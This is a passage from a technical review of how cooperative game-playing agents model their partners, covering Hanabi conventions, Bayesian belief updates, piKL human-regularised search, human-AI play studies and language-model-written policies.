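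If the searcher hints the rank first, IGGI can't prove that the card is playable, so it doesn't play it. Piers uses probabilities, and if it sees no 1s in the searcher's hand, 12 of the 14 remaining 1s are playable. That is well above its 60% threshold, so it plays the card and the team loses a life. Hinting the colour first would have been safe, because only two of the nine remaining blue cards are playable. Both orders look safe in the simulations, so the search will hint the rank first if that has even a slight advantage.

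Search tends to pick moves that the model overrates, even when the model has no overall bias. Suppose 20 moves are each worth 15 points, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 15.9 on average, so the move the search picks will score about 0.9 points less than estimated. If the moves differ in value, the search may pick a worse one for the same reason. More simulations don't help, because they only measure the model's predictions more precisely. A deeper search compares more plans, so it has more chances to pick one that the model overrates.

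The bridge program modeled its opponents with a clone of WBridge5 and learned to exploit the clone's mistakes. An agent that trains with a single partner can have a similar problem. Canaan and colleagues trained a learning agent called Rainbow with IGGI, and the pair averaged 11.01 points. The same agent scored 2.83 with Internal, 2.08 with Outer and 0.37 with a copy of itself. The researchers suggest this may be because IGGI never plays a card that is only probably playable, so the agent may never have learned to avoid giving misleading hints.

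### When beliefs about a partner become correct

A searcher with several candidate policies may discover the right one during play. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) study this in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, using a program that weighs its candidates with Bayes' rule, like the searcher in the pursuit domain. They prove that the program's predictions eventually come as close as we like to the true probabilities of future play if the other player keeps to one policy, that policy is among the candidates, and every candidate starts with a probability above zero.

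The program may still never find out which candidate is right. In one of their examples, two candidates cooperate as long as the program does, and differ only in how likely they are to retaliate if it stops. If the program always cooperates, it predicts every move correctly but learns nothing about this difference. This is a problem for a searcher because it also has to predict how its partner would respond to moves it hasn't tried. Similarly, a Hanabi searcher can't learn whether its partner follows Piers's low-token rule if the team never runs low on tokens.

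Bayes' rule can also fail if the other player switches between policies. Suppose one candidate policy always chooses A, another always chooses B, and the player switches between them at random. Once the player has taken both actions, each candidate's probability is zero because it ruled out an action that occurred. Albrecht and colleagues therefore consider adding the likelihoods of the actions instead of multiplying them.

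Summing the probabilities creates a different error. Suppose the player always chooses A, and the candidates are "always A" and "A or B with equal probability". Each move adds 1 to the total for the true policy and 0.5 to the other, so the beliefs settle at two thirds and one third instead of 1 and 0. The proof that sums give the right answer holds only if the candidates become deterministic and stop choosing the same actions as one another. Hanabi policies rarely satisfy this, since many would make the same obvious play.

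These results apply to the long run, but a partner in Hanabi may make only 30 moves. In experiments with simple repeated games, the program often identified the true policy among ten candidates in three to five rounds. Even so, its initial beliefs could affect its payoffs long afterwards, because they influenced its first moves and the other player adapted to those moves. The theory also assumes that everyone can see the full state of the game, which isn't true in Hanabi.

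A program can sometimes succeed even if all its candidate models of the other player are wrong. Suppose the other player alternates left, right, left, right, and the program has to match its move once. One candidate always goes right, and the other repeats left, right, right. Both wrongly describe the player's pattern but correctly predict "right" for the second move, so the program succeeds by that move at the latest. If its only candidate alternates right, left, right, left, the program will choose the opposite move every time and never succeed.

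Albrecht and colleagues call a set of candidate policies "critical" if it can trap the program in situations where it keeps choosing actions that it wrongly predicts will succeed. If the set isn't critical, and the program only chooses actions that it might also have chosen if it knew the other player's true policy, it is just as likely to complete the task as it would be with that knowledge. (This version of the result assumes no penalty for taking longer.) So a model's wrong predictions can be harmless, provided they don't change the program's choices in a way that matters. But checking the condition beforehand requires knowing the other player's true policy, and the theorems concern finishing a task, whereas a game of Hanabi always finishes and what matters is the score.

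Beliefs also can't show that every candidate is wrong, because they only measure how likely each candidate is relative to the others. Albrecht and colleagues propose a separate statistical test. The program simulates what a candidate might have done at each past turn and scores how well those moves fit the candidate's predictions. It then checks whether the partner's real moves fit unusually badly by comparison.

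Suppose a candidate model of the partner gives 90% probability to one move on each of 20 turns. It should be right about 18 times. If the partner makes the predicted move only 12 times, the candidate is almost certainly wrong, because a correct model would do that badly in only about one game in 2,400. Bayes' rule could still give it nearly all the weight if the other candidates fit even worse. A searcher that also checks how often each candidate's predictions should be right against how often they are can reject this one and switch to a more cautious plan.

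### Strong players who can't play together

Agents trained by self-play provide the clearest evidence of the harm hidden conventions can do. Such an agent doesn't need an explicit partner model, but its training adapts it to a partner that plays exactly as it does.

Bard and colleagues took the ten best agents from separate training runs and had every pair play 1,000 games. According to Bellemare in *A Cooperative Benchmark*, agents that scored over 23 points with copies of themselves averaged 2 or 3 with the other agents. A simple strategy that gives random hints averages 5.1. The drop looks larger because teams that lose all their lives score zero, a rule that Bard and colleagues say matters much more with unfamiliar partners than in self-play.

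They also tried pairing their agents with SmartBot, which interprets every move as if its partners were SmartBots too. SmartBot crashed and ended the games because its partners made moves that it treated as impossible. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the teams then scored zero.

The Rainbow agents seemed more promising because separate training runs produced nearly the same strategy. When Canaan and colleagues tested five of them in two-player games with one another, they averaged between 18 and 19 points. The researchers hoped this meant that the agents relied on the literal content of hints, which would also suit rule-based partners. But the five agents averaged only 3.7 to 4.7 points with a set of seven partners made up of the 2017 rule lists and a random player. Those seven partners averaged 10.4 points when each played with a copy of itself.

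The Rainbow agents did best with Piers and the van den Bergh rules, scoring about 8 points with each and about 4 with IGGI. According to Bard and colleagues, Rainbow agents mostly give rank hints, which typically mean that the partner's newest card is playable. Piers and the van den Bergh rules will sometimes play a card without being certain it is playable, while IGGI plays only when it is certain. All five Rainbow agents shared a convention, so testing them only with each other could not reveal that they depended on it.

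Training with all seven partners raised the agent's average score with them to 10.4. The agent scored only 5.6 with a copy of itself, however, so it still couldn't play well with every partner.

### What newer training methods changed

Training methods have since become much better at avoiding arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced a method that shuffles interchangeable labels, such as the colours in Hanabi, separately for each player during training. A code like "red means play your first card" then fails, so the agents have to learn to coordinate without it.

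*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game where two players each choose one of three actions. They score 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, and −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third, they score 1. Agents trained by self-play settle on the first or second action, so agents from separate runs average 0 together. Agents trained by Other-Play settle on the third action and score 1 with any agent trained the same way.

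Forkel and colleagues found that a standard learning method could do this in Hanabi without any shuffling. Training often includes a bonus for keeping an agent's choices unpredictable. They made this bonus five to eight times larger, and after training had the agent always take its most probable action. With a large enough bonus, they prove for an idealised form of training, every run ends at the same policy, and that policy doesn't favour one interchangeable label over another. The average Hanabi scores were:

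| Players | Small bonus, self-play | Small bonus, separate runs | Large bonus, self-play | Large bonus, separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

So self-play doesn't inevitably lead to the collapse that Bard and colleagues saw, and comparisons with standard training need care. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that its method loses less than standard training when agents from separate runs play a small version of Hanabi. But both methods used a bonus of 0.001, a fiftieth of the value that worked for Forkel and colleagues in two-player games, so standard training might have done better with a different bonus.

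A large bonus doesn't work in every cooperative game. In Yokai, it closed the gap between self-play and play between agents from separate training runs only when it was so large that the agents could no longer play well.

Separate runs of one program are also much more alike than two strangers. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by training Other-Play agents for Yokai with 22 variants of the code. Eleven variants produced competent agents, which averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants, so the details of the code made no clear difference. But every agent in this test used Other-Play, so the test didn't cover partners that follow an undisclosed list of rules.

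Other tests do pair agents from different methods. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) finds that its agents, trained by self-play, do about as well with agents from other training runs as with copies of themselves. They also cooperate better than older agents do with partners from several other methods. In *JaxAHT*'s tests with unfamiliar partners, the two methods that model the teammate scored markedly lower in a small version of Hanabi than a standard method that doesn't, possibly because learning to predict the partner interfered with learning to score.

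## Does planning with a model of human play work with real people?

A searcher can't look up a human partner's policy, and people differ in skill and conventions. But records of human games can show how people usually play, so the searcher can use a model trained on those records to predict its partner's actions.

### How people read hints

*The Convention Gap* tests whether players learn more from their partners' choices than the literal content of the hints. For each card played, it calculates the chance that the play would fail, given only the visible cards and the literal hints. In 425 two-player games from hanab.live, a site whose community publishes its conventions, this chance averaged 31.4%, but only 5.3% of the plays failed. The difference is evidence that partners' choices conveyed something beyond the literal hints, but it doesn't measure how much. Players could prove that their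 card was playable in only 42% of plays. A searcher that modelled these people as IGGI, which plays only cards it can prove are playable, would fail to predict the other 58%.

The same work analyses 2,040 games from a 2017 study by Eger and colleagues, in which 228 people played with hand-written agents. The agent called Outer gives informative hints without accounting for how the person will respond. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. Full does the same and also treats the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

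| Partner | Average chance of failure, from literal hints | Plays that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% |
| Another person (hanab.live) | 31.4% | 5.3% |

The study assigned the agent at random for each game, and Outer's disadvantage also appeared among people who had played with more than one agent. This suggests that choosing hints by their likely effect on a person helps, even when the model of that person is simple. Still, when people played a card that no hint had pointed to, it failed 84% of the time with an AI partner, compared with 22% in the human pairs. People may have been reading meanings into the agents' moves that weren't there, though the two groups also had different players.

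### Keeping a search close to human play

A search can exploit a clone's mistakes, as the bridge program did, and with a human partner this can lead to moves that confuse the person. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL that makes a search favour moves people would make. In the form used for Hanabi, the program chooses action $a$ with probability

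$$P(a) \propto \pi_h(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $\pi_h(a)$ is the probability that a human-like policy, called the anchor, would choose action $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the search's estimate of the score after that action. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the anchor influences the choice.

The rule comes from a trade-off between scoring well and playing like a person. It gives the policy $\pi$ that maximises

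$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) - \lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_h(a)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart.

Suppose that people in some position give a colour hint 90% of the time and a rank hint 10% of the time. The search expects 18 points after the colour hint and 19 after the rank hint. With $\lambda = 1$, the rank hint's weight relative to the colour hint is $0.1 \times e^{1} \approx 0.27$ to 0.9, so the program gives it 23% of the time. Other values of $\lambda$ lead to different choices:

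| $\lambda$ | Chance of the rank hint |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |

The program imitates people almost exactly when $\lambda$ is large, and when $\lambda$ is very small it takes the move the search rates highest, provided the anchor gives that move some probability.

In a cooperative game, the program can take the action with the greatest weight, which is the one with the highest $Q(a) + \lambda \ln \pi_h(a)$. At $\lambda = 1$, it would choose the rank hint only if that hint were worth at least 2.2 points more than the colour hint. The difference is smaller than that, so the program gives the colour hint.

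Planning that stays moderately close to human play can improve predictions of people as well as play. In chess, a clone of players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves. Jacob and colleagues raised this to 54.3% by adding a tree search that has much the same effect as the piKL rule. When they weakened the clone's influence further, accuracy fell to 52.4%. Some versions of the search beat the clone in over 90% of games and still predicted people better than the clone did. Search probably improves prediction because strong players plan ahead, which a clone without search imitates poorly.

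The setting that best predicts individual moves may still not match people's skill. *AssistanceZero (2025)* used piKL to simulate people building houses. The version with the strongest pull towards cloned play predicted moves best but completed only 36% of the house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. A weaker pull gave 44%, which was closer to the human figure, and the weakest gave 60%.

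### The three steps of piKL3

Hu, Wu and colleagues used this idea to build a Hanabi agent called piKL3 (*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, 2022). They first trained a model to imitate the players in about 240,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena. The model predicted 63.6% of the moves in games left out of training and averaged 19.72 points when playing with a copy of itself. The people in the training games averaged 15.88 points. The model scored higher partly because it always took its most probable move.

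The agent then took three steps to build:

1. **Make a stronger human model.** Two players search with the piKL rule, using the clone as their anchor. Each has its own $\lambda$, drawn from around 1, 2, 5 or 10, to represent different levels of skill. A new network learns to imitate 250,000 of these games.
2. **Train a best response to that model.** This network learns by playing with the stronger human model. It chooses moves by the greatest-weight rule with $\lambda = 0.1$, so the clone matters mainly when moves are nearly equal. A move that people make 1% of the time must be worth about 0.4 points more than one they make half the time.
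3. **Search during real games.** The program samples its own hand from a learned belief, as in Learned Belief Search, and runs 5,000 rollouts in which the partner follows a version of the human model. The best response is now the anchor, with $\lambda = 2$. If it prefers its own move by nine to one, the search needs an expected gain of 4.4 points to overrule it.

The last step is meant to catch serious mistakes. A person may lead the game into a position that never came up when the best response was trained, and its choices there can be arbitrarily bad. A short simulation will often expose these mistakes.

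Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with a plain best response to the original clone, which was trained without any pull towards human play and did not search. The plain best response averaged 23.19 points with the clone, 3.5 more than the clone scored with a copy of itself. The best response in piKL3 averaged about the same, between 22.99 and 23.34 points, although its partner, piKL3's human model, was much stronger than the clone. Those averages were only 0.7 to 1.2 points higher than the human model's self-play scores.

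Hu and colleagues suspect that the plain best response overfitted to the clone. For example, it could have found an unusual hint that makes the clone play the right card by accident. The score alone doesn't prove this, since a weak partner also leaves more room for legitimate improvement.

### Playing with people

Hu and colleagues tested the agents with 56 people, ranging from newcomers to experts. Each person played one game with piKL3, one with the plain best response and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. Players couldn't chat. To hide which partners were programs, all partners had random usernames and the programs waited before moving. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

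| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The difference of 0.45 points between the two agents is not significant. Hu and colleagues conclude that both outperformed the human experts, but this is uncertain because piKL3 led the experts by 2.64 points, only about 1.4 times the standard error of that lead if we treat the two sets of games as independent. Comparing each tester's own games could give a clearer answer, but the published results don't include this.

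Experts did best with other experts, probably because they knew the same conventions. Beginners did better with either program than with an expert. The programs had learned from games by players of many skill levels, while experts may give hints that a beginner doesn't know how to interpret.

In another experiment, experts alternated between piKL3 and the plain best response for up to 20 games. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned 60 cents per point. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the best response ($p = 0.097$), and got a perfect score in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the best response ($p = 0.058$). Both results favour piKL3, but neither is significant at the 5% level.

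Even a clear win for piKL3 would not have shown that searching during play was the reason, because the agents also differed in their human models and in whether their training favoured human-like moves. Hu and colleagues didn't have enough games to test the effect of each difference separately. Both agents had trained with a model of human play, so the experiments can't show how much such a model helps.

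### The partners people prefer

Scores don't fully capture what an agent is like to play with. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with SmartBot and three with an agent trained by Other-Play. The players didn't know which agent was which. The two agents' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and felt that it understood them better.

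The 19 more experienced players were especially negative about the Other-Play agent, but rated SmartBot about the same as the less experienced players did. After the Other-Play agent failed to act on several hints, one player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some players stopped trying to work with it. Siu and colleagues point out that Other-Play doesn't remove every hidden convention. Some of its agents use colour hints to tell a partner to discard the fifth card, which a person would have no reason to expect.

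Neither agent had a model of human play, so this study doesn't test whether such a model would make an agent a more pleasant partner. The study does suggest a reason to use the piKL rule even if the rule doesn't change the score, since human-like moves should be easier to understand, but Hu and colleagues compared their agents only by score.

More recent studies measure both. Yang and colleagues had people play a cooking game with three anonymous agents, including PIP, which predicts its partner without searching. People scored better with PIP and rated it more highly as a partner. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed questionnaires for rating an AI partner's cooperation and the sense of being a team. In three studies with 409 people, one using a cooperative card game, the ratings distinguished between better and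 worse partners.

### Programs that stand in for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* provides programs that imitate them. Its creators cloned 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. They then improved the clones by self-play, minimising

$$(1-\lambda)L_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{stand-in}}).$$

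The first term rewards good scores, and the second penalises departures from the clone. This applies the idea behind piKL to training instead of search.

In three-player games, the clones lost all their lives in 66% and 76% of games, and the extra training cut this to less than 0.4% for the finished stand-ins. The two-player stand-ins still predicted 63% of human moves, three and eight percentage points less than the clones they came from. They also gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information about the cards they played. But this evidence that the stand-ins play like people comes from game records, and their creators left tests with real people to future work.

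Entrants may learn from only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. They then play 1,000 games with the stand-ins through an online service, which keeps the stand-ins' networks private. The average scores in 2025 were:

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
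| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by regularised self-play | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone, without the data limit | All games | 22.59 | 18.80 |

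Off-Belief Learning trains agents in levels. An agent at the lowest level interprets its partner's past moves as if they were random, so it learns little from them beyond their literal content. An agent at each higher level interprets them as if an agent one level below had made them. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with many partners that were trained by self-play and saved at different stages of their training.

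Off-Belief Learning did best in the two-player ranking without using any human games. A few thousand records were evidently too few to give the other methods an advantage. With the full collection, the best response to a clone scored 22.59, close to the 22.76 that the stand-ins scored with copies of themselves. A model of human play can therefore be very useful if there is enough data. However, the stand-ins had learned from the same collection, which probably favoured the best response to the clone.

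The released records are also unrepresentative. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI (2026)* notes that all the two-player games scored at least 13 points and none ended with the loss of the last life. They averaged 23.45 points, compared with 18.52 in a broader sample from the same site. An agent that learns from the released games will have few examples of how people play when a game is going badly.

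The challenge also measures how well agents predict human moves, using the cross-entropy loss described earlier. The two-player clone had the lowest loss of the entrants, 0.86, but the worst score. The best response to that clone scored 17 points more but had a loss of 10.82. Guessing evenly among 20 moves would give a loss of about 3, so the best response must often have given almost no probability to moves that people made. Predicting a partner's moves and choosing good moves are different tasks, which is a reason to model the partner with a clone and play with another policy.

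DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, chose its moves based on a written description of the game. Adding a description of the H-Group conventions raised its two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91, but it scored zero in at least half its games with or without them. In three-player games, it did better than every other method that kept to the data limit. These results come from only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other methods.

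### Conventions from a written guide

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues tested newer agents with the two-player stand-ins. Off-Belief Learning scored 19.70 in their runs, compared with 21.04 in 2025, so it is safest to compare agents only within their table. They also used Will-Hanabi, a hand-written bot that follows the basic H-Group conventions.

| Agent | With separate runs of the same method | With the human stand-ins | With Will-Hanabi |
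|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a large bonus for unpredictability | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on a program by GPT-6 Astra, conventions given | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

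The self-play agents in the first row are Forkel and colleagues' agents, which did so well with agents from separate runs. They scored less than half as much with the human stand-ins.

The language models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra wrote their Hanabi policies as computer programs, which they tested and revised in self-play. The hybrid is a neural network trained by self-play, with a penalty when its choices differ from the program's. Like piKL, it uses an anchor, but one that comes from a written guide to human conventions rather than thousands of recorded games. The hybrid scored higher with the bot Will-Hanabi than the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi averaged with a copy of itself.

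The hybrid doesn't search during play, and all its partners in these tests were programs. The results show that a written guide can help an agent follow human conventions, but not how well the hybrid would do with people.

### Letting people say what they want

A searcher has less to infer if people can tell it their plans. *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies this in Gnomes at Night, where two players move one token through a maze. Each player sees different walls and can move the token only where their own maze allows. Players take turns controlling the token and may make several moves per turn. They can also communicate a multi-step intent by marking a series of squares they want their partner to visit.

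Their method, IntentMCTS, gives the agent a bonus in its simulations for moving onto a marked square. The bonus is 1 for the last square and less for earlier ones. Since each step subtracts 1 from its reward and reaching the goal adds 100, the agent can still leave the marked path if it finds a much shorter route.

The agent also keeps a belief about the walls in its partner's maze. If the partner moves from one square to another, the agent becomes more confident that the way is open. If the partner chooses a different direction, the agent treats this as weaker evidence of a wall, since the partner may not have wanted to go that way. The method has no separate model of the partner's policy. On the partner's turns, the tree search selects moves with the UCB formula, as ordinary MCTS does.

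Eighteen students each played three games with IntentMCTS, three with a single-step search that used only the next marked square to break ties, and three with an agent that followed the shortest path it could find. Over 54 games per agent, IntentMCTS succeeded in three more games than the single-step search (5.6 percentage points) and ten more than the shortest-path agent (18.5 points). Because the first gap is only three games, the advantage of a multi-step intent over a single step is uncertain.

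The students also reported less frustration and greater satisfaction with IntentMCTS. Some still became frustrated when it seemed to ignore the path they had marked.

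## Can language-model agents infer a partner's strategy and change their plans?

A language model can take the place of a partner model by predicting what a particular partner will do, from a description or from the partner's moves so far. It can also write a complete policy meant to suit partners it knows nothing about. (DeepSeek-R1 did neither in the 2025 Hanabi challenge, where it only chose its own moves.)

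A system called Hypothetical Minds makes its predictions in plain words. The language model writes several guesses about the partner's strategy and predicts the partner's next behavior from each. It then judges which predictions came true, and the program updates each guess's score $v$ by

$$v \leftarrow v + 0.3\,(r - v),$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. A guess that starts at 0 reaches 0.76 after four correct predictions in a row. The program stops writing new guesses once one has passed 0.7, but a single wrong prediction would take this one back to 0.23. The model can consider strategies that nobody listed beforehand, which Bayesian updating over a fixed library can't do. However, the score gives an easy prediction as much credit as a surprising one.

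### Working out what the other cook is doing

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, use a language model to choose their agent's actions but not to predict its partner's. The agent, BayesBeliefAgent, plays a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players make and deliver burritos. The language model chooses the agent's next skill, a task of several steps such as washing a plate, and ordinary code carries it out. The agent sees how its partner moves but has to infer which skill the partner is carrying out.

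The program uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each possible skill, much as other agents do for each policy in a library, but it bases these probabilities on at most ten of the partner's recent actions.

The prior probability of each skill is proportional to the number of times the partner has completed it, plus one. If there are 20 skills and the partner has completed ten tasks, five of which were washing plates, then washing plates starts at 6/30, or 20%, and a skill the partner has never used starts at 1/30.

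The agent has no copy of the partner's code, so it uses its own code to estimate how likely each action is under each skill. This assumes the partner carries out each skill the way the agent would, so a partner that takes an unusual route to the sink may seem to be doing something else.

### When to drop a plan

A searcher in Hanabi plans afresh on every turn, so a new belief can affect its very next move. BayesBeliefAgent may spend up to 30 steps on one skill, and it normally calls the language model only when a skill ends. It interrupts a skill early if all of these conditions hold:

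- The partner's recent actions had a combined probability below 4% under the skill that the agent thought most likely.
- That skill had been the agent's best guess for at least three updates, with a probability of at least 65%.
- The agent is in the middle of a skill and has not interrupted one in the last six steps.

The program checks for a contradiction before it updates the belief. The update might change the best guess to a skill that explains the partner's new action, and the check would then find no contradiction.

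The 4% threshold can trigger false alarms because the combined probability of the partner's actions shrinks with every step, even if the partner does what the agent expects. For example, ten actions with a 70% chance each have a combined probability of 2.8%. It probably caused few false alarms in practice, since the agent averaged fewer than ten interruptions per game of 2,400 steps.

### The belief-action gap

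An agent can know what its partner is doing and still duplicate the work. For example, it might be on its way to wash a plate, recognise that its partner has started washing, and carry on to the sink anyway. Goel and colleagues call this the belief-action gap. They measure how often the agent chooses or continues a skill that doesn't complement its partner's, counting only the decision points where it has correctly identified the partner's skill. People decided which skills counted as complementary.

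An experiment compared BayesBeliefAgent with ProAgent, a language-model agent that also predicts its teammate's intentions but doesn't interrupt a skill when those intentions change. The partners were 12 trained policies with different preferences, such as washing plates or fetching mushrooms.

| Kitchen | Agent | Partner's skill identified | Belief-action gap | Complementary skill within three steps of a contradiction |
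|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | ProAgent | 78% | 41% | 39% |
| Open | BayesBeliefAgent | 79% | 20% | 66% |
| Ring | ProAgent | 71% | 38% | 43% |
| Ring | BayesBeliefAgent | 71% | 28% | 54% |
| Forced Coordination | ProAgent | 60% | 47% | 26% |
| Forced Coordination | BayesBeliefAgent | 61% | 42% | 31% |

The agents identified their partners' skills about equally well, so BayesBeliefAgent's advantage came from how it used that knowledge. Its language model also receives the belief as part of its instructions, but interruptions seem to matter more. In the Open kitchen, with partners that specialised in plating and washing, the full agent scored 1,533. It scored 1,405 with interruptions alone, 1,190 with the belief in its instructions alone, and 1,080 with neither. In the Ring kitchen, however, with partners that specialised in fetching ingredients, the version with neither did best, and scores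 varied widely from game to game.

BayesBeliefAgent's method mainly saves computation, since agents that replan more often score about as well but call the language model many more times. With the same plating and washing partners, an agent that replanned every ten steps scored 1,490 points and replanned 43 times per game, while BayesBeliefAgent interrupted itself only twice. Letting a second language model decide when to replan gave 1,480 points and 119 replans.

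Two agents trained by reinforcement learning to play with unfamiliar partners were tougher competition, and at least one of them beat BayesBeliefAgent in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group. The partners changed tasks during a game, but they followed fixed policies and never changed their overall strategy.

### Writing a policy for a stranger

Hayler and colleagues asked five language models to write programs for several small games, including Cat & Dog. Each program can play both roles, so it can be paired with itself, another program by the same model, or a program by a different model. In Cat & Dog, removing the wall guarantees 5 points, while a light signal that both players interpret the same way earns 10.

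| Model | Same program in both roles | Two programs by this model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Nearly all the programs relied on a light signal, but they assigned it different meanings. Some matched "cat" with "light on" because each came first in its pair. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matches "cat" with "off".

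Chirra and colleagues tested newer models as coding agents, which could also revise their programs after trying them out. Each agent had up to two hours per policy and was told to prepare for partners written independently. The agents wrote policies for Hanabi, Yokai and Overcooked V2. In Yokai, players secretly look at face-down cards and move them into groups by colour. In Overcooked V2, one player may not know the recipe. In its "demonstration" kitchens, the informed player can reveal the recipe by starting to cook it. The "grounded" kitchens have a button that displays the recipe for a small penalty. In the "test-time" kitchens, the players have to develop their own signals.

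The table gives each agent's self-play score followed by its score with programs from separate runs:

| Game | Best earlier method, separate runs | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration kitchen (simple) | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Grounded kitchen (simple) | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Test-time kitchen (simple) | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Yokai, nine cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 6.3 / 6.5 | 7.1 / 6.9 |

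Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in this version of Yokai, though over only 25 games. Programs written by different models also cooperated well, and Astra and Fable did best together.

### Do similar models just share habits?

Shared habits clearly explain some of the older results. Gemini's programs agreed on what the light meant because Gemini kept assigning it the same meaning, and the agreement failed when the partner came from another model.

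A model can also rely on a shared habit that doesn't exist. Hayler and colleagues had GPT-5.2 play Alice in Cat & Dog directly, without writing a program, and it removed the wall about 75% of the time. When they told it that Bob was an identical copy of itself, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time. Instead, it almost always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't use the light to identify the animal.

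Several checks make habit a less likely explanation for the newer results. Chirra and colleagues worded the instructions differently for every run, so matching prompts alone can't explain why the programs matched. Memory of the benchmark isn't needed either, since Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens but beat every earlier method in all of them. In two kitchens designed for the study, its programs scored 66 and 77 when paired with programs from separate runs, compared with 31 and 36 for agents trained by ordinary self-play.

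A model that can answer questions about a convention may still not use it in play. Astra scored 85% on questions about the H-Group conventions for Hanabi, but the programs it wrote for three-player games without the written guide began a finesse in only 0.35% of the positions that allowed one. The programs it wrote with the guide did so in 43%.

The strongest evidence that compatibility did not come only from shared habits is a test that changed the goal. When the researchers asked the same models to maximise self-play scores instead, the more capable models wrote programs whose scores fell more when paired with programs from separate runs. Shared habits alone should have made the programs compatible under either goal. The models may still share general knowledge of how a kitchen works, which none of these tests can remove.

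### Learning a signal during the game

Permuting the signals tests whether programs can build a convention as they play. Hayler and colleagues used a ten-round game similar to Cat & Dog, in which Alice knows which of two levers is correct and Bob has to choose one. In the ordinary version, Alice shows Bob a square or a circle. In the permuted version, she presses a button marked "apple" or "banana", and Bob sees a square or a circle. Neither knows which button produces which shape, but each button produces the same shape in all ten rounds.

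No habit about labels can help in the first round. But if Bob sees a square and then learns that the red lever was correct, Alice can press the same button whenever red is correct again. Revealing the lever every round guarantees 50 points. The programs' average scores were:

| Version | Same program | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signals | 96 | 76 | 25 |
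| Permuted signals | 73 | 55 | 51 |

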